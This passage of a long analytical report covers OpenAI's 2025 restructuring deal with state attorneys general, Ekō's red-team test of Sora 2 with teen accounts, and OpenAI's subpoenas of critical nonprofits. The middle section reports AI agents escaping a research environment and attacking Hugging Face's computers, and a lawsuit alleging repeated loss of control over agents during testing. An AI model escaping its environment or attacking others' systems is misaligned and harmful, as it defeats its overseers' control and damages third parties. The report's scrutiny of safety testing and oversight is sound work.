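Critics disagreed about whether this was a victory. Not For Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's mission, and described the loss of nonprofit control over AGI as "poignant". Public Citizen, an American consumer group, called the new structure "impermissible". Marc Toberoff, Elon Musk's lawyer in the suit against OpenAI, said the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*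 (2025).

Much of this disagreement is about what to compare the deal with. It is clearly better than the December plan, but that plan was only OpenAI's first proposal. If the attorneys general had succeeded in blocking the restructuring, the old structure would have stayed in place. Compared with that structure, the public lost legal control over most of OpenAI's decisions. The best counterargument is that the old control was hard to use. When the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, he was back within days. The attorneys general have now gained specific written commitments to enforce and regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders. If they use these narrower powers, they could protect the public better than broad control that nobody dared to use, but in October 2025 there was no evidence yet that they would.

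Ekō took the harsher view in a press release the following month, saying the deal gave investors "far greater influence" in exchange for "limited conditions". Ekō mentioned the safety conditions but left out the nonprofit's power to appoint the corporation's directors, although Ruby-Sachs had welcomed nonprofit control in May.

### Who changed OpenAI's mind?

Both attorneys general were already looking into the plan before Ekō's petition drew attention in spring 2025. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened her review on 9 October 2024, in response to news of the plan. Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had been investigating for a year and a half. Jennings says OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control "after engagement and prompting" by both attorneys general.

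Other campaigners also acted before Ekō did. *List of petitions against OpenAI's for-profit move*, a post on an effective altruism forum, starts with Public Citizen in September and Meta in December 2024. Meta competes with OpenAI and was the main target of Ekō's election ad tests. Ekō is not on the list, but that means little because the list seems to stop in April 2025.

Two of the April campaigns gave the attorneys general legal arguments. More than 50 Californian organisations, later known as EyesOnOpenAI, petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, which the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* valued at up to $300 billion. They cited charitable-trust law, which requires a nonprofit's assets to stay dedicated to its charitable purpose and gives the attorney general a duty to ensure that they do. Not For Private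 Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that removing nonprofit control would breach the duty owed to the public and exceed OpenAI's powers under its founding documents.

OpenAI (2025) answered the Californian petition in a letter to Bonta on 15 May, saying that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" and that the nonprofit would remain in charge. No comparable reply to Ekō is known. Altman did not say which "civic leaders" had persuaded him, and Not For Private Gain thanked EyesOnOpenAI, former employees and then "all the other public advocates" for improving the outcome.

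Even EyesOnOpenAI's claim to credit is hard to establish. The title of *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, by two of its members (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026), claims more than the dates support, since Bonta says his investigation began about a year before their petition. They may still have affected what he asked for.

Ekō's share of the influence is even harder to determine. Its petition added public support to a demand that others had already made, and that support may have mattered to Bonta, an elected official. But he answers to California voters, and the coalition did not say how many of its 110,000 backers lived in the state. If the attorneys general would have insisted on nonprofit control anyway, the petition changed nothing. OpenAI later subpoenaed Ekō, so it had noticed the group, but this does not show that the petition affected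 its plans.

### The Sora 2 test

Ekō criticised the October deal in a report about children, published on 21 November 2025. The report covered Ekō's test of Sora 2, an OpenAI model that makes short realistic videos from written prompts. The Sora app had a feed of recommended videos, much like TikTok's.

The researchers opened four accounts registered to 13- and 14-year-old boys and girls, according to Futurism's *OpenAI’s Sora Is Letting Teens Generate Videos of School Shootings*. They used simple prompts to make 22 videos that Ekō judged harmful, including school shootings, a girl snorting a painkiller and scenes suggesting self-harm. Some videos showed Black boys as armed or aggressive when the prompt had not mentioned race. Ekō's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (2025) adds that the feed recommended antisemitic caricatures, racist memes and violent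 animations within minutes of sign-up.

A critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *OpenAI Sora 2*, says that 61 per cent of the attempts in Ekō's full report produced harmful content. If the 22 videos were the successes, the researchers made about 36 attempts, and Sora either refused the other 14 or so or answered them with something harmless. Ekō's press release does not mention any such attempts.

OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* promised limits on mature output for younger users, a feed designed to be appropriate for teenagers, and parental controls. Its *Sora feed philosophy* says that guardrails block harmful videos before Sora makes them, and that filters remove unsuitable ones from teenagers' feeds. Ekō's examples show that the guardrails and the filters both failed at times. OpenAI is not known to have replied to the findings, and Futurism's article includes no response from the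 company. Ekō acknowledged that OpenAI had "moved quickly to tighten moderation" after the launch.

Like Ekō's ad tests, this test gives little evidence of how often the safeguards fail, and four accounts are too few to estimate how many teenagers made or saw such videos. Ekō reported no results from adult accounts, so it is unclear whether the protections for teenagers made any difference. The recommendations are the more worrying finding, because a teenager could see those videos without asking for anything harmful.

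The test is also weaker evidence about the restructuring than Ekō suggested. Ekō said the findings raised "serious questions" about the newly approved conversion, but OpenAI had launched Sora 2 under its old structure at the end of September 2025, four weeks before the deal. The test does support Ekō's complaint that regulators were relying on safeguards run by OpenAI itself.

Others reached similar conclusions about the app. Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, rated Sora 2 an "Unacceptable Risk." In *Urgent Demand to Remove the Sora 2 AI Video Tool*, the consumer group Public Citizen asked Altman to withdraw the app.

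OpenAI did close Sora, but gave other reasons. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported in March that the company wanted to narrow its focus and that Sora was using a lot of scarce computing power. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the app and website closed on 26 April 2026, and access for outside developers was due to end on 24 September. Bad publicity about teenagers may have made the decision easier, but there is no evidence that it caused the closure.

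### The first year of the new structure

OpenAI has narrowly met the deal's condition on board membership. The attorneys general required the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, to have within a year at least two directors who did not also sit on the corporation's board. OpenAI added the second, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review that critics of the deal published a year after it, reports that the other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on both boards, including two finance executives who joined in July.

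The same review objects to OpenAI's dealings with companies in which its leaders have a personal stake. Its largest example is a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman and two other OpenAI leaders hold shares. The Foundation's directors are supposed to guard against such conflicts, but most also sit on the board of the company that signs the contracts.

In June 2026 OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a public share sale. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that within days 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company over user safety, data practices and child protection. EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to revisit his agreement before any sale and asked the federal securities regulator to make OpenAI disclose the risks of its structure. Aguilar and Bracy point out that the Foundation's control rests on a special class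 of stock, so it could sell its whole 26 per cent and still choose the directors. They also say no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation had received fair value. Delaware did hire the investment bank Moelis as an independent adviser to analyse the deal, but the state's announcement gives no valuation.

The most serious challenge to the new structure came in July 2026, during OpenAI's own testing, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a research environment and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The safety committee had authority over this kind of testing because it oversees how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them. OpenAI has since asked California's governor for stronger safety rules, including independent audits.

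Bonta sued both the Foundation and the corporation in November 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then obstructed the state's investigation by withholding details.

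The suit strengthens Ekō's case that the regulators relied too much on OpenAI's own safety mechanisms. The deal had provided for regular meetings to give the attorneys general "timely information", but a year later Bonta complained that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The suit also shows that the state can act without relying on nonprofit law. The complaint's first page cites statutes on unfair business practices and public nuisance, which Bonta could have used against an AI company that had never been a charity.

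## Why did OpenAI subpoena Ekō, and was the subpoena justified?

OpenAI subpoenaed Ekō in 2025, saying it wanted to know whether Elon Musk, who was suing the company, was behind the groups campaigning against its restructuring. It had some grounds for asking about Musk, but much weaker grounds for demanding information about all of Ekō's funders and all of Ekō's documents about how OpenAI is governed. At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas of this kind. The best evidence of the wording comes from the subpoenas to two of the others, Encode and the Midas Project, which an OpenAI executive posted online.

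### Musk's lawsuit

Musk helped found OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In August 2024 he sued in a federal court in California, claiming that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to benefit humanity in favour of business (Fortune, 2025). In February 2025 he and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the company, and its board refused. In March the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, declined to halt OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. She called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, according to the timeline in Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*.

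OpenAI countersued Musk in April 2025, accusing him of trying to damage the company through press attacks, social media campaigns, "harassing legal claims" and "a sham bid" (OpenAI, 2025). Gonzalez Rogers ruled in August that he had to face these claims, NDTV reported. The countersuit is the main legal basis for the subpoenas, because it made Musk's conduct towards OpenAI an issue in the case. If he had secretly paid others to campaign against the company, OpenAI could have used that as evidence of harassment.

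### How a third-party subpoena works

Before a US trial, each side can demand documents from the other in a stage called discovery. A third-party subpoena extends these demands to someone outside the lawsuit. A lawyer in the case can issue one without first getting a judge's approval, so a subpoena does not mean that a court thought it proper.

The documents a subpoena demands must be relevant to a claim or defence, and the demand must be proportionate to the needs of the case. Relevance is easy to show, since a document need not prove anything by itself. Proportionality is harder. To judge proportionality, a court weighs how much the information matters against the work of producing it, and considers whether the sender could get it more easily elsewhere. The sender must also take reasonable steps to spare the recipient undue burden and expense.

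A recipient who thinks a subpoena demands too much can object in writing, normally within 14 days. The recipient then does not have to produce the disputed documents unless the sender gets a court order. The recipient can also go to court first and ask a judge to quash (cancel) or narrow the subpoena. Ignoring it risks a finding of contempt. Many disputes never reach a judge because the lawyers agree on a shorter list of documents.

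Lists of members and donors have extra protection under the First Amendment. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, to hand over its members' names, because exposure would frighten people away from joining. The federal appeals court that covers California applied the same principle to a private lawsuit in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010). Under *Perry*, a group must first show that disclosure would probably deter people from associating with it. The side seeking the information must then show that the information is highly relevant and unavailable by other means, and that the request is no wider than necessary.

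### What OpenAI demanded, and from whom

Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, gave the clearest public description of Ekō's subpoena. *OpenAI #15*, a newsletter post by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces his account. Page said that all the subpoenas he knew of demanded all documents about OpenAI's governance and information about every funder, and he used Ekō's as his example of the governance demand. He was not neutral, since he had worked with several of the recipients on the Not For Private Gain letter, but the texts that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, posted contain both demands.

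OpenAI made nine requests of Encode, a three-person policy group. Several covered any part Musk had in founding Encode, any donations from him "directly or indirectly", and any coordination with him, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute on matters concerning OpenAI. Another covered bids to buy OpenAI. The most disputed requests went well beyond Musk. OpenAI wanted the identity of everyone who had ever given Encode money, with the amount and date of each gift. It also wanted everything Encode had on OpenAI's structure and on SB 53, a California bill on AI transparency and whistleblowers that was still before the legislature.

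If OpenAI used the same wording for Ekō and held the group to it, complying would have taken an enormous amount of work. The Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee, would have a short list of donors because it took in less than $75,000 in a year, but Ekō's list would cover hundreds of thousands of small online gifts. A demand for all documents about changes to OpenAI's structure would also cover the petition's signatures, drafts of campaign emails and correspondence with the rest of the coalition.

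The Verge's report on the subpoenas, by Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, identifies seven recipients. They differed a good deal in how close they were to Musk or his lawsuit:

| Recipient | Connection with Musk or the case |
|---|---|
| Encode | Filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments |
| Future of Life Institute | Had taken money from Musk in the past |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | OpenAI alleged a link to Musk |
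| San Francisco Foundation | Had told OpenAI it had no relationship with him |
| The Midas Project | Filed no brief; denied any funding from him |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Filed no brief |
| Ekō | Filed no brief |

Encode filed an amicus brief, in which an outsider advises the court on a question in the case. According to Page, the brief addressed whether stopping the restructuring would serve the public interest, and it disclosed its funders. Delaware's attorney general also filed an amicus brief.

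### Was it reasonable to ask about Musk?

Kwon defended the subpoenas on social media in October 2025. He said Encode had sided with Musk without fully disclosing its funding, which raised "legitimate questions about what is going on", and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. He also said that after Musk sued, several other groups "ran campaigns backing his opposition to OpenAI's restructure", and that OpenAI wondered who was funding them and whether they were coordinating. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, also said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

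Public records do not list all of Ekō's donors, so OpenAI could not have used them to settle whether a competitor was funding the group. It was also plausible that a competitor would try to stop OpenAI's restructuring, because Meta had openly opposed it in December 2024.

But OpenAI had little reason to suspect Ekō in particular. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field it was "really hard" to see how the nonprofits' funding was relevant to the lawsuit when the suggested links to Musk were so speculative. Page said the only basis OpenAI had given for suspecting a connection was that the groups opposed its restructuring. Dozens of Californian charities and several former OpenAI employees also opposed the restructuring.

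Ekō's record also makes Musk an unlikely backer. Kwon described some of the campaign groups as newly formed, but Ekō had been pressing companies since 2011. Its German ad test had exposed failures at X, Musk's platform. If OpenAI asked Ekō about Meta, as it asked Encode and the San Francisco Foundation, that was even stranger, because Meta was the main target of Ekō's ad tests. A secret funder might choose a group that criticises him because it would look independent, but OpenAI would need some evidence for that.

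Even so, it would have been reasonable to ask Ekō only whether Musk, or anyone acting for him, had given it money or helped to plan its campaign. Answering would have taken little effort. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that if OpenAI had only asked his organisation about its funders and its contact with Musk, "maybe you could argue it was in good faith". Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, also didn't mind a question about Musk's money.

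The San Francisco Foundation says it told OpenAI's representatives, months before OpenAI subpoenaed it, that it had no financial or other relationship with Musk. As a party to a lawsuit, OpenAI could fairly want documents to back up this informal denial, though it could have asked for far fewer.

### Was it reasonable to ask for so much?

OpenAI had already asked Encode for everything about donations from Musk, including indirect ones, so its separate demand for a full list of funders mostly added the names of other funders.

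The best argument for requesting the full list of funders is that Musk could have given money through an intermediary without the recipient knowing. But where money reaches Ekō through the Tides Foundation, the list would show Tides and not the original donor. Musk was a party to the case, so OpenAI could ask him for records of his own gifts, though he may not have been a very helpful source. In August, OpenAI's lawyers complained that his side had explained a lack of documents about the takeover bid by saying people had mostly talked in person or by phone. Donations, however, leave bank records even when nobody writes about them.

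The demand for everything about OpenAI's structure is harder to defend. Most of what Ekō had on the subject would have been ordinary campaign work. Handing it over would have shown OpenAI who its critics were talking to while the attorneys general were still deciding whether to allow the restructuring. Johnston said the equivalent demand to him amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

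Kwon replied that asking for "all" documents is standard language, which the lawyers on each side then negotiate down. That is often true, and it is a fair answer to critics who treated the first draft as OpenAI's final demand. But a small nonprofit has to find a lawyer before it can negotiate, and the rules require the sender to avoid imposing an undue burden. Standard language also doesn't explain why the requests covered SB 53. Kwon himself wrote that OpenAI had been asking "for some time" who was funding Encode's work on the bill, so its interest went beyond lawyers' habit of asking for everything. OpenAI reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about two other California bills, one of which might have barred the restructuring.

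In August, a judge in Musk's case who had allowed discovery about his takeover bid said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery" that OpenAI was attempting. On 29 August a magistrate judge, who handles such disputes before trial, postponed further discovery about the bid and Meta's part in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). Calvin cited the court's criticism in Encode's defence, but that criticism concerned the takeover bid and did not decide whether nonprofits had to name their donors. It does suggest that OpenAI would have struggled to justify broad demands on a subject further from the centre of the case. The Future of Life Institute still received a subpoena on 2 October.

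If Ekō had gone to court, it would probably have defeated the demand for its full list of donors, at least under the *Perry* test. OpenAI could have asked only about gifts from Musk, without learning any other donor's name. A judge might well have allowed that narrower request.

### Was OpenAI trying to intimidate its critics?

Calvin said OpenAI used its fight with Musk as a pretext to frighten critics and to imply that Musk was behind them all. Page thought the subpoenas were "either a fishing expedition or deliberate intimidation", and that the result was the same either way because lawyers are expensive.

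The strongest evidence of intimidation is whom OpenAI subpoenaed and how much it demanded. Page pointed out that the recipients he knew of had all campaigned against the restructuring, and most had no part in the lawsuit. The way OpenAI delivered the subpoenas is weaker evidence. Calvin was alarmed when a sheriff's deputy came to his home at dinnertime with a subpoena addressed to him personally. Kwon said that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its usual delivery company, that deputies often do this work part-time, and that someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange the delivery.

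There is also evidence against a deliberate plan. OpenAI was in a large lawsuit with Musk and did suspect him of organising attacks on it. The requests that Kwon published from Encode's subpoena were for documents, and a company that mainly wanted to frighten people might have demanded testimony as well. OpenAI also did not target every critic. The Tech Oversight Project, which had published a long critical report on OpenAI with the Midas Project, had not reported a subpoena by 20 October 2025.

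Timothy Lee, a journalist, said that in 20 years of covering such cases he had never seen a company behave like this. He suggested that OpenAI may instead have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Mowshowitz objected that Kwon had defended the subpoenas rather than apologising for them. Kwon's defence shows that a senior executive approved of the subpoenas afterwards, but it doesn't show why OpenAI sent them.

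Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the company in response to Encode's account. "This doesn't seem great," he wrote, adding that OpenAI should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He did not accuse anyone of planning to intimidate. But he thought he might be risking his career, so his criticism deserves more weight than the same words from a rival or a campaigner.

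The public evidence does not establish OpenAI's intent. The costs to the recipients are clearer, although most of the information about them comes from the recipients. Grimmelmann said that searching for the documents would be expensive and that fighting the subpoena in court would cost about as much. He suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

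Johnston had a more lasting problem, as he could not find legal insurance for the Midas Project after receiving the subpoena. Every insurer he approached refused, at least one of them because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Futurism quoted him as saying that "making them uninsurable" is another way to constrain an organisation's speech. This was a real harm from criticising the company, whether or not OpenAI intended it.

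Ekō is much larger than Encode or the Midas Project and could more easily afford a lawyer, though its auditors had doubts about its finances that autumn. It is unclear what the subpoena cost Ekō. Ekō continued to criticise OpenAI afterwards, including in its Sora 2 report that November.

### What came of the subpoenas

Encode objected in writing and refused to hand over its private communications. Calvin says OpenAI never replied. According to Kwon, Encode's lawyers similarly said that some of the documents did not exist and refused to provide others, and "Discovery is now closed, and that's that." Johnston also did not produce everything OpenAI had asked for. It is unclear whether Ekō objected or handed anything over, and OpenAI is not known to have asked a court to force Ekō to comply.

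OpenAI is not known to have shown any link between Musk and Ekō, but it has kept up its wider accusation against him. In April 2026 Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for possible "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). On a web page about the dispute, OpenAI says that Musk and his intermediaries ran a smear campaign and that there is evidence he coordinated with Zuckerberg. The page names none of the seven nonprofits, although OpenAI would have had good reason to name one there if it had found that Musk was paying it. The omission is only weak evidence that there was nothing to find, because the groups may have handed over very little and court rules can keep documents from discovery confidential.

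Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. He wanted up to $134 billion in damages, a reversal of the restructuring, and the removal of Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. Musk promised to appeal, PBS reported.

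OpenAI won because Musk had missed a three-year deadline, and nothing in Ekō's files could have affected that. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, as Fortune (2026) noted, or consider OpenAI's argument that Musk had himself behaved improperly. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* says that argument was about his efforts to hire away OpenAI's staff. The outcome does not make the subpoena improper, since OpenAI could not have known in 2025 which of its defences would succeed.
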